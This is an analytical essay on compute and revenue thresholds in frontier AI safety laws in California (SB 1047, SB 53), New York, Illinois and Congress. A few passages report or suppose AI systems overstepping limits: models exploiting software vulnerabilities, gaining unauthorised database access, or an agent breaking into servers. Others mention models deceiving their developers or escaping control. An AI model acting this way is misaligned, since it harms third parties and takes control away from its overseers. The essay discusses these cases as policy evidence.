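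Wiener mainly defended the compute threshold. He argued that average performance rises predictably with computing power, although performance on any particular task is harder to predict. Testing suggested that existing models lacked the hazardous capabilities but showed warning signs, so he thought it prudent to test any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The case for the performance clause, given in the Senate analysis, was that more efficient training would soon make 10^26 insufficient. After the veto, the newsletter Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defended clauses of this kind as "a bit of a fudge" that a fast-moving industry sometimes makes necessary. That seems fair, but such a clause does not tell a developer whether its planned model is covered.

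Legislators also removed a second capability test, which had exempted some models from the bill. Before training a covered model, a developer could certify under penalty of perjury that it qualified for a "limited duty exemption" because it would not have hazardous capabilities. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition called this a catch-22 because a developer could not test a model before training it and, as the coalition read the bill, could not train it before determining whether it qualified. Senate staff replied that the coalition had misread the bill, which let a developer that could not rule out hazardous capabilities train the model if it took the required precautions.

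The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed in June that it was confusing to ask for a judgment about a model that did not exist yet, and its amendments removed the exemption. Its staff added that exempting some models made little sense in a bill that treated models above a certain size as inherently risky. The exemption had made the numeric threshold work much like the EU's rebuttable presumption, except that in California the developer decided whether its own model qualified. Without it, a developer whose model exceeded both thresholds had no way to show that the model was harmless. The staff considered this acceptable because they thought the duties were "not onerous".

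### A threshold the agency could raise but hardly lower

The Assembly committee gave a regulator power to update the compute thresholds. Its staff thought 10^26 operations might prove too high or too low. Better data and designs might one day make a model trained with 10^25 operations capable of catastrophic harm. Models trained with 10^26 might also turn out to be harmless, and in five years it might make no sense to test them rigorously when other models had used a thousand times as much compute.

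The final text required California's Government Operations Agency to update two compute thresholds by January 2027 and every year after that, one for training a new model and one for fine-tuning a covered model. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models had to approve the changes. The agency had to consider how much computing had gone into models identified as likely to cause critical harm, similar federal thresholds, and the views of industry, academics and the open-source community. If it did nothing, the original thresholds stayed in force. The agency could not change the $100 million and $10 million cost floors, which would rise only with inflation unless the legislature amended them.

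The agency could have removed models from coverage by raising the main compute threshold, but lowering it would have done little, because a model also had to cost more than $100 million. If the agency had lowered the threshold to 3 × 10^25 operations in 2027, a run of that size would have fallen well below the cost floor, at about $30 million in 2024 prices and less if computing had become cheaper. Assembly staff wrote that the legislature might need to change the cost floor if models trained with 10^26 operations became cheap and proved dangerous. Officials chose only to raise the supercomputer thresholds, whereas SB 1047 itself would have made a useful reduction almost impossible.

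The staff were most doubtful about the fine-tuning threshold, because small amounts of training can change a model's behaviour. They cited a leaked estimate that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, and OpenAI's statement that its models begin to change after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. The threshold was 30% of the main one, which for GPT-4 would be about 3.9 trillion tokens, nearly 20 million times the amount that starts to change its behaviour. The original developer would have been responsible for any model fine-tuned below the threshold, and the staff were not sure that it could guarantee such models were safe.

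The 5 June text had set the threshold at a quarter of the computing used to train the original model, close to the one-third test that the European Commission adopted in 2025. Later in June the committee replaced it with the absolute figure of 3 × 10^25 operations. For an original model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, this lowered the threshold from 1.25 × 10^26, so developers making large modifications would have become responsible for their models after much less computing.

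The $10 million floor, which the drafters added after June, seems to have left a gap for cheaper fine-tuning. The final text made the original developer responsible for "covered model derivatives", but it listed fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the term excluded a copy that somebody had fine-tuned for $1,000 to remove its safeguards. But the original developer still had to assess in advance the risks of other people modifying its model.

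### Reasonable care

Legislators removed standards from the coverage test but kept one in the main duty. A developer of a covered model had to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from crimes committed by a model with little human supervision. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Some duties were much more precise, such as having an independent audit every year from 2026 and reporting safety incidents within 72 hours.

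The bill listed four factors for deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, all "relevant but not conclusive". They were the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks. As in *Tunkl*, a court would have had to weigh the factors itself.

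The wording of the duty became more familiar as the bill was amended. Until May, a developer that wanted the exemption had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of hazardous capabilities, which sounds close to proving a negative. The June version required "reasonable assurance", defined as less than full or practical certainty. The final phrase, "reasonable care", comes from ordinary negligence law. Californians already had a general duty to take ordinary care not to injure others, and courts had applied it for generations, though never to frontier models. For the performance clause, developers would have had no past cases showing what counted as similar performance.

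A standard also causes companies fewer problems in a duty than in a coverage test. A company unsure how much care is reasonable can take more, and each extra precaution probably reduces its legal risk, but a company unsure whether the bill covers it has no comparable middle course. More companies would also have had to check whether the bill covered them than to work out what reasonable care meant, so the break-even formula favours a rule for coverage and a standard for conduct.

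Courts would still have had to work out much of what the duty required. The Senate staff worried that the bill used the word "reasonable" so often that it would be hard to interpret, and they wanted concrete benchmarks that developers could follow and prosecutors could enforce. Wiener replied that nobody could yet specify all the appropriate safety practices because the field was still changing. The comparison with competitors would have made the duty easier to interpret, but the few covered developers would largely have set the standard for one another. A violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could bring a civil penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute (about $10 million for a $100 million run), and up to 30% for later violations.

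### The veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected to basing coverage on a model's size. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so, and that regulating only the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". The Livermore laboratory had used the same phrase about supercomputer controls that did not account for clusters. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and would apply strict requirements to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted regulation to be based on an empirical analysis of how AI capabilities were developing.

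The point about small models was correct, and the June amendment had strengthened it by removing the only clause that could cover them. But that clause measured general performance, so it would have covered only small models that were good at many things and could have missed a dangerous specialised biological model. SB 1047 had no separate threshold for biological models, as Executive Order 14110 did. The bill protected employees of covered developers who reported serious dangers from any of their employer's models, including uncovered ones, but this would not have helped at a company that trained only small models.

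Newsom's point about use is harder to apply to the harms the bill addressed. A test based on use suits a hiring tool, because the harm comes from the employer's decision. But someone who wants help with a weapon can get it from a general-purpose chatbot that nobody has deployed in a high-risk setting. Wiener told KQED that people were already trying to cause such harms, and that the question was whether large models would make it easier. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, argued that the state has to regulate how companies develop these systems because it cannot enforce limits on how people use them. A test based on use would also come too late for precautions during training, when a developer may not know how its customers will use the model.

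Transformer made the most detailed case for keeping compute thresholds. Like the Institute for Law & AI, it treated them as a first filter, with safety tests then determining the restrictions on a model. It argued that without a filter, every new model would need expensive tests for dangerous capabilities. Startups could not afford these tests, and they would be wasted on most models. Other measures, such as the number of users, track performance less closely and are often available only after release. Transformer accepted that compute thresholds are poorly suited to problems such as racial bias or fake sexual images, and that compute might become a weaker guide to capability after models such as OpenAI's o1. It suggested counting the compute used in later training or in answering questions.

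SB 1047 worked much like this filter. Size determined which developers had to assess their models, and the bill banned a release only if the risk was unreasonable. Newsom's contrast between computation and "actual risks" therefore described two stages of the same bill. The disagreement was over which models should have to be assessed, and his message contained no test that a developer could apply before training. The filter would still miss a dangerous capability that first appeared in a small model. Its defenders were betting that such capabilities would emerge first in the models that used the most computing.

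Wiener also defended the cost thresholds, saying they would exempt most smaller startups, according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024). When Newsom vetoed the bill, he asked a group of experts to propose a better basis for regulation. Fortune (2024) reported that the group would be led by Fei-Fei Li, an AI researcher and startup founder who had been one of the bill's most vocal opponents.

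## California's SB 53: a number for coverage, broad duties for conduct

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly one year after he vetoed SB 1047, and the new law took effect in January 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). SB 53 kept SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations but dropped its duty of reasonable care. The largest developers must instead write, publish and follow their own safety rules. Legislators drew on the advice of the experts Newsom had convened after the veto, though they ignored some of it.

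### What the experts wanted from a threshold

Fei-Fei Li led the expert group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in June 2025. The report takes no position on any bill. It treats a threshold as a simple rule for deciding which entities a policy covers, and calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary".

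They distinguish four kinds of threshold by what each one measures. A threshold can measure the developer, for example by its revenue. It can measure what the model cost to build, in computing, data or money. It can also measure what the model can do, for example on benchmarks, or how much impact it has, for example through its number of users. They compare these options on three practical criteria: when the quantity becomes known, whether anyone can measure it, and whether people outside the company can verify it. Applied to frontier AI, the criteria give roughly these answers:

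| What the threshold measures | When the quantity is known | Measurable? | Verifiable by outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer (annual revenue) | Before training | Yes, from the accounts | Yes, if the company publishes its accounts |
| Cost (training compute) | Estimate before training, total afterwards | Yes, once everyone agrees what counts | Only roughly without the developer's records |
| Model (benchmark results) | After training | Yes, but people disagree about which benchmarks matter | Yes, with access to the model |
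| Impact (number of users) | After release | Yes, given a definition of a user | Hardly, since the company holds the data |

No kind of threshold does well on every criterion. Revenue is the easiest to establish in advance but gives little information about a model. Benchmark results are the most informative but arrive too late for duties that begin before training. The criteria also cover only how easy a threshold is to administer, so even Diver's example of a ban on pilots whose surnames end in a vowel would satisfy all three. Bommasani and colleagues therefore want policymakers to state their intended outcome and then design the threshold to fit it.

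They only weakly support using compute as a metric. They write that it may work best, if it is used at all, as an initial filter that picks out developers for closer scrutiny with little effort, and the Institute for Law & AI recommends the same role. They prefer it to other measures of cost because data and money are hard to compare across developers. But they doubt that any single metric can serve every policy, and they want officials to be able to replace a metric as well as change its value, as the EU's Annex XIII allows. The supercomputer controls show why the power to replace a metric matters, since Commerce took far longer to replace its faulty unit than to change the threshold.

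### Two lines

The California Department of Technology reproduced SB 53's main definitions in its 2026 request for public comment on them. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. This part of the coverage test is a standard, like the EU's "significant generality". Like SB 1047, SB 53 has no separate threshold for biological models.

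The total in the definition includes computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards), whereas the executive order left open whether these counted. A frontier developer is a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and who has used or intends to use enough computing to cross the threshold. A company that plans to exceed 10^26 operations is therefore a frontier developer from the first day of training.

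The definition is less clear when two companies work on the same model. Suppose company A trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and releases it, and company B trains it further with another 6 × 10^25. The total is 1.2 × 10^26, so the result is a frontier model. But neither company used enough computing alone, so on a literal reading neither is a frontier developer or owes any duties. The state could argue that B's total includes the original training run, but that reading would also turn anybody who lightly fine-tuned an open model above the threshold into a frontier developer, which legislators are unlikely to have meant. In the EU, B would clearly become a provider, because it used more than a third as much computing as the original training run.

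The other threshold is revenue. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Revenue therefore affects only how much a covered company has to do. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a fast-growing company gets some delay before the full duties apply. If a company trains a frontier model and earns $300 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027, it has the lighter duties throughout 2027 and the full set from January 2028.

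Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports a worry that companies will avoid these thresholds by training models just below 10^26 operations or arranging their business to keep revenue below $500 million. The clause on affiliates makes it harder to stay under the revenue threshold, since a company cannot do so by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary. A company that stops training at 9.9 × 10^25 operations faces no similar obstacle, though it gives up the advantage of a larger model.

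### Why legislators added revenue

When Senator Wiener announced an expanded SB 53 in July 2025, the bill used only the compute threshold. Committee staff then quoted the working group's view that compute is best used as a first filter, and Wiener agreed to add a second condition, annual revenue above $100 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) explained in its July analysis that this would limit the bill to major developers and spare smaller startups. The staff took the figure from a transparency proposal that Anthropic, one of the companies the bill was meant to cover, had published nine days before the hearing.

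The working group's doubts about compute do not really support this amendment. A filter lets officials look more closely at the companies it catches, whereas a second condition releases some of them without review. The group had also cautioned against thresholds based on general properties of a company. It wrote that small companies can develop influential and risky models, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and that such thresholds might catch huge companies in other industries that were only experimenting with AI. The first problem remains under SB 53, but the second does not, because a company must also cross the compute threshold.

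The drafters raised the figure to $500 million in September and turned it from a condition of coverage into the line between lighter and heavier duties. In its September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the increase among changes meant to address opponents' concerns and gave no calculation for it. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations still objected. They quoted the working group's warning and argued that the bill should focus on a model's risk rather than its developer's size.

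Their letter claimed that the bill now applied to models above 10^26 operations only if the developer also had $500 million in revenue. That overstates the problem, since smaller frontier developers still have some duties. But as the committee staff describe the bill, its civil penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so the revenue threshold determines which frontier developers face it. Removing that threshold would not by itself bring in a company like DeepSeek if it trained a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, because the compute threshold would still exclude it.

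### Safety frameworks that companies write

The September analysis sets out what each group of developers must do:

| Duty | Any frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | None | Write, publish and follow one, and review it every year |
| Report on each new frontier model | Contact details, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions | The same, plus summaries of risk assessments and of outsiders' part in them |
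| Risks from using models inside the company | None | Send the state a summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The same |
| Honesty | No materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | The same, plus none about following its own framework |

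The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including the capability thresholds it uses to identify a dangerous model, the precautions it takes when a model crosses them, its cybersecurity, and its use of outside evaluators. The committee staff stressed that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. A developer must explain how it decides that a model is too dangerous to release, but the law doesn't set the threshold.

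SB 53 combines a rule and a standard in an unusual way. The legislature wrote a broad duty, each company specifies in writing how it will meet that duty before it acts, and the state can then hold the company to what it wrote. The company's framework works like a rule for the company, which can read it and know what to do. The Attorney General, who enforces the law, can compare the company's conduct with a written commitment, which is easier than arguing about reasonable care. The company bears most of the promulgation cost and also chooses how strict the rule will be.

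Suppose one company promises that outside experts will test every new model for 30 days before release, and another promises "appropriate external testing". If the first company releases a model after 20 days of testing, it has broken its framework and faces a penalty of up to $1 million. If the second tests for two days, the Attorney General has to argue that two days was not "appropriate". The law therefore gives a company some reason to promise less, or more vaguely. The company can also loosen its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Public criticism and the requirement to define capability thresholds may discourage that, but the penalty will not.

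*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which proposes a common minimum of protection against AI-assisted cyberattacks, also points out that SB 53 penalises a developer for failing to follow its own framework, not for missing a shared minimum. The paper concludes that outsiders could already check part of such a minimum, but that enforcing it would take something like the EU's code of practice or a successor to SB 53.

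Some of SB 53's duties contain numbers. A risk is catastrophic if it could contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. These numbers can also draw the line in the wrong place. The July version required developers to report any loss of control over a model that damaged property, but the September version covers loss of control only if it causes death or injury. Developers must also report harm on the catastrophic scale, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An AI agent that broke into another company's servers and did $10 million of damage could fall outside every category.

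### Broad duties now, specific ones later

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues argued for starting with broad duties in *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a year before SB 53 passed. They call a standard a "principle", such as a duty to make frontier AI systems safe and secure, and contrast it with a rule that tells developers which testing protocol to use. They recommend that governments begin with high-level principles, though some requirements could be rules from the start. They also recommend that regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers comply, and that governments urgently build up their regulators' capacity. In their view, the requirements should probably become more specific over time.

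The recommendation depends on seven assumptions that Schuett and colleagues state. They assume that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve those practices. They assume that regulators have limited expertise and information, and are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. They also assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, so oversight has to be close, and that frontier developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty. Anyone who rejects these assumptions, they write, may prefer to rely more on rules. More specific duties would therefore become suitable as safety practices settle and regulators learn enough to write them.

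The assumption about uncertainty justifies the $500 million threshold better than the committee's own reasoning does. A company with a large legal department can work out what a vague duty requires more easily than a startup can. SB 53 imposes its open-ended duties only on companies above the threshold, while smaller frontier developers mostly have to disclose a short list of facts about their models.

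The argument for a broad duty depends mostly on the assumptions about knowledge, as the first section's invented figures can show. Suppose that California wrote a detailed testing protocol and rewrote it every year for $5 million, and that six companies each released four models a year and took fresh legal advice each time. Applying the protocol would cost an average of $40,000 per release, so the yearly total for 24 releases would be about $6 million, including the rewriting. Under a broad duty, each release would cost $400,000, or $9.6 million in all. On legal costs alone, the protocol would be cheaper by about $150,000 per release, even though it covers only six companies and needs rewriting every year.

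But a protocol that tests for the wrong things could easily cost more than $150,000 per release, given that the models cost more than $100 million to train and the harm is catastrophic. The argument for broad duties therefore depends on not knowing what a good protocol would contain, and it weakens as that becomes clearer.

California followed the advice about broad duties more closely than the advice about oversight. The July version of the bill required annual independent audits from 2030, but the drafters removed that requirement in September. The enacted law requires a developer to describe how it uses outside evaluators, but not to use any. SB 813 and AB 1405, which Newsom signed in September 2026, set up a register of AI auditors and a state credential for some of them, but they do not require any developer to undergo an audit (Mondaq, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework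 For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*).

Schuett and colleagues warn that specific rules can lead to box-ticking. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* raises the same concern about one of SB 53's most specific duties, which requires companies to file quarterly summaries of internal risk assessments even when nothing has changed. The duty is more flexible than that criticism implies, because a developer can propose another reasonable schedule. The state will still need staff who can read the summaries and act on them.

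### A department that can only recommend

The July version of the bill let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation from 2027. The new definition could have used capabilities or money instead of compute, but the Attorney General could not have extended the bill to less well-resourced developers, or those far behind the frontier, without a new statute. If such developers turned out to create a substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General would have had to propose a remedy to the legislature.

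The September amendments removed this power and instead require the Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether and how to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Only the legislature can change them. If it does nothing, the thresholds stay at 10^26 operations and $500 million, and the revenue threshold does not rise with inflation as SB 1047's cost thresholds would have done.

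*Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, reproduced on Public.Law, requires the department to consider similar thresholds elsewhere and to align with any federal definition as far as the law's purposes allow. The department must also consider how early a company can find out whether the law covers it, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. These last factors closely resemble the working group's criteria, with simplicity in place of measurability.

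The legislature told the department to consider replacing the compute metric, but also to prefer metrics that are simple and can be determined early, the qualities for which legislators chose compute. Committee staff expected that the department might recommend a test based on capabilities, but these instructions make that difficult because such a test does worse than compute on both qualities.

Under its instructions, the department should also aim for a definition of a frontier model that applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". This describes a model's position relative to others, not its danger. If the leading developers moved on to runs of 10^28 operations, the department could follow its instructions and recommend a higher threshold, even though models at 10^26 would be no safer than before. The European Commission faces the same difficulty because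 it aims to single out the most advanced models.

The department accepted public comments on all three definitions until 1 June 2026. California's tracker, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed no recommendations in early August, and none appears to have followed by late November.

Critics of the fixed number doubt that the recommendations will be enough. The committee staff noted that more efficient training could leave the number too high. Reason Foundation questions whether the department can persuade the legislature to act. Anthropic supported the bill but also asked for a broader compute threshold in the future, according to La Nación's *Respaldada por Anthropic*.

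The legislative schedule partly supports the critics. SB 53 passed in one year and took effect the next January. If legislators handled the first recommendations on the same schedule, new definitions would apply from January 2028, when the old ones would be two years old. The median supercomputer threshold lasted about one year. If training efficiency doubled every year, a run using a quarter of the threshold's compute would by January 2028 match one at the threshold.

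On the other hand, an advisory process makes it harder to raise the threshold on incomplete analysis, as Commerce did with its supercomputer threshold. In California, the department has to give its reasons in a report to the legislature, which has to approve the change in a public vote.

### The first year

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to implement SB 53. Its lead writer, Scott Singer, was also a lead writer of the working group's report, and Cuéllar contributed to both, so they are partly assessing their own proposal. *Trust but Verify* argues that SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws. Companies hold most of the expertise, so the law relies on them to design their safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check their claims.

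On this view, the looseness of the duties is temporary and useful, because regulators can compare several companies' frameworks and see which practices work. But Kotowski and colleagues' condition for this kind of learning may not hold with so few frontier developers. If all developers adopt weak frameworks, regulators will learn little about what a strong one would cost.

Singer and colleagues write that California still has to decide, among other things, which companies the law should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. More detailed frameworks would make the duties more like rules. This could happen without a new statute if developers converged on common practices, because each framework has to explain how the developer incorporates national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. Singer and colleagues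 also consider SB 53 only a first step. They write that risks that were hypothetical when it passed are now documented, since models have exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

On 18 November 2026 Newsom proposed further rules, releasing recommendations from a panel of four experts. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state, "not companies themselves", would set baseline standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing throughout training and deployment. The state could also order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that developers would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report critical incidents.

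These proposals move from broad duties towards specific ones under closer oversight, as Schuett and colleagues predicted, but they come less than 14 months after Newsom signed SB 53. The state has probably not learned enough in that time to write good detailed standards. The summary of the proposals does not specify tests, and the incidents of 2026 are better evidence that companies' own practices were inadequate than of what should replace them. After a year, the assumption that developers under light oversight would choose good ways to meet broad duties looks weakest.

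Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and they will have to decide who must follow the new standards. Newsom's release refers to standards for "all AI companies", which would make SB 53's thresholds irrelevant to the new standards. If legislators reuse SB 53's definitions instead, the threshold of 10^26 operations will determine which companies must submit to independent testing. A mistake in the threshold will then matter much more than it does now, when the main consequence of crossing it is having to publish a document.

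## California's line in New York, Illinois and Congress

New York and Illinois adopted SB 53's thresholds before California's Department of Technology had published its first review of them. Both states use 10^26 operations to define a frontier model and $500 million in revenue to decide which developers have the heavier duties. New York began with a different test but dropped it to match California's. Two House proposals of 2026 also use 10^26. Anthropic has proposed a lower figure, 10^25, and David Sacks, the venture capitalist whom President Trump chose in 2024 as his AI adviser, objected to it.

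### New York's first test

The New York legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, about three months before Newsom signed SB 53. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, the same two conditions as in the final version of SB 1047.

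New York added a clause on knowledge distillation, in which a developer uses a large model or its outputs to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if its computing cost more than $5 million. The bill that the New York State Senate first published set no minimum cost for distilled models. The clause covered capable models that compute thresholds tend to miss, since a distilled model's own computing total can be low. The European Commission's counting rules leave the larger model's computing out of that total.

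The clause brought in few new companies, because the duties applied only to a "large developer", a company that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. Anyone who had trained an ordinary frontier model automatically met the spending condition, since one such model cost more than $100 million. The condition therefore mattered only for companies whose frontier models were all distilled. A company that distilled another firm's frontier model using 3 × 10^25 operations would spend about $30 million at 2024 prices. The result would be a frontier model, but the duties would not apply until the company had trained four of them. A company that spent just over $5 million on each would need about 20. The clause mostly extended the duties of large developers to their own smaller models.

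### What New York gave up

When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, she and legislative leaders agreed to replace its compute-cost thresholds with a $500 million revenue test and to lower its penalties (Loring, 2026). The New York State Senate (2026) published the amending bill in January, and it became law in March. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

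| | Passed in June 2025 | As amended |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute | A foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| Distilled models | Included if the distillation cost more than $5 million | No clause |
| Later training | Not mentioned; the cost covers only the final training run | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications count |
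| Which developers have duties | Those that have spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models | All frontier developers, with heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue |

The amendment widened the law by counting models trained with more than 10^26 operations however cheap computing becomes, but it narrowed the law in other ways. Under the first version, a company with $200 million in revenue that spent $120 million on a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations would have had every duty, including a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under the amended act it has the lighter duties, and the ban is gone for everyone. The amended text also does not mention distillation, although an early summary in National Law Review said the act would still cover distilled models. New York thus dropped the only part of its test that could cover a model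 trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations.

New York kept an exemption for academic research that California lacks, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The new act also makes it easier for outsiders to check which companies are covered, because large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with an office in the Department of Financial Services, which publishes a list of those that have filed. New York City's hiring law has no such list. The listed companies share the cost of running the office, so the revenue threshold also determines who pays for the regulator.

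### Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026. The enacted law sets its compute threshold at 10^26 operations, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The engrossed version that preceded final passage, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, repeats New York's amended definitions almost word for word, including the $500 million revenue threshold and the rule that later training counts toward the compute threshold.

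Illinois defines a frontier developer differently, which could matter to companies that build on other people's models. California and New York define one partly by how much computing the company itself "has used, or intends to use". Illinois refers only to a person who trains a frontier model using enough computing to meet the definition, which counts the computing used in the original training run. In the previous section's example, two companies each contributed 6 × 10^25 operations to one model, and on a literal reading California's law covered neither. In Illinois, the company that finished the model would find it harder to argue that it had no obligations. But a strict regulator could also apply this wording to a firm that had only lightly fine-tuned an open model above the threshold.

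Illinois also attached a heavier duty to the thresholds it copied from California. From January 2028, large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year, which National Law Review describes as the first such requirement in any state. An error in the thresholds will therefore matter more in Illinois than in California. The bill encourages, but does not require, frontier developers to report incidents involving their models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

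### Evidence or convenience

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a "common state-level regulatory model" emerging from the three laws. All three use 10^26, but the record gives little evidence that each legislature studied where to set the threshold and reached that figure itself. New York's amending bill opens with ten legislative findings about innovation, transparency, incident reporting and catastrophic risk, none of which mentions training compute. The figure came from Executive Order 14110, where it was an interim value.

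The reason for the revenue threshold is better documented. Hochul negotiated it to align New York with California and create "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", as quoted in National Law Review. That reason would apply to any number California had chosen.

A shared threshold helps companies, but the saving comes mainly from a common way of counting. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that each law reaches any developer whose models are available to users in that state, so a developer anywhere in the world may have to check all three. In the first section's invented example, advice under a rule costs $20,000, so checking three unrelated rules would cost $60,000 and checking one shared rule would cost $20,000. The $40,000 difference hardly matters to a company that spends $100 million on a training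 run. It is also an overestimate, because once a company has a total, it can compare it with three thresholds as easily as with one. But if one state priced the final training run and another counted operations in every stage, a company would need two sets of records.

The states did not treat convenience for companies as decisive elsewhere either. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident where California gives 15 days, and Illinois added audits. These differences cost a company far more than a second compute threshold would. Legislators departed from California on duties, where they had their own views, but kept the 10^26 figure. A lack of evidence for any other number explains this at least as well as a wish to spare companies trouble. Copying the figure also reduces a legislature's promulgation cost almost to nothing. If writing the rule costs no more than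 writing the standard, and the rule's misfits are small, the break-even formula favours the rule from the first case.

Copying the threshold also means that any flaw in it affects three states, which have no joint way to correct it. California's department must recommend changes every year from January 2027, New York's office from January 2028 and the Illinois emergency management agency from January 2029. These agencies can only recommend changes to the thresholds, and each legislature must act separately to adopt them. The two supercomputer thresholds, which also changed by separate procedures, diverged after 1998. The threshold is also becoming less selective. Crowell & Moring reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations now, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

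### The bills in Congress

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). A frontier model is again a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. But a company is a frontier developer only if it and its affiliates also had more than $50 million in combined revenue in the previous calendar year. The heavier duties apply above $500 million in revenue.

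A well-funded laboratory that has not yet sold much would therefore owe nothing under this draft, however large its model. The sponsors changed that in the narrower bill they introduced on 23 July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and a referral to two committees. The bill has three tiers:

| Tier | Training compute | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months |
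|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations | No minimum | No minimum |
| Large | The same | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large | The same | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

The bill includes affiliates' spending and counts money when a company pays or owes it, even if the company's accounts spread the cost over several years. A developer that buys $1 billion of chips for training could reach the spending threshold at once, though it would have to separate those chips from chips that serve customers. Both the spending and revenue conditions must hold, so a laboratory with $4 billion in spending and $20 million in revenue would stay in the lowest tier.

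The FRONTIER Act lets a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the thresholds but not lower them. An increase would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. The Under Secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years and aim to cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in algorithmic efficiency. Those advances are the main reason to lower a compute threshold. If models trained with 3 × 10^25 operations proved dangerous in 2028, the Under Secretary could find the threshold too high but could not reduce it. The FRONTIER Act rules out any reduction, whereas SB 1047's cost floor would have made a useful one almost impossible.

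*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, presents the bill as a way to prevent a patchwork of state regulations. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets of the bill's clause overriding state rules. Those three laws have similar coverage tests, so any patchwork is mainly in the duties they impose.

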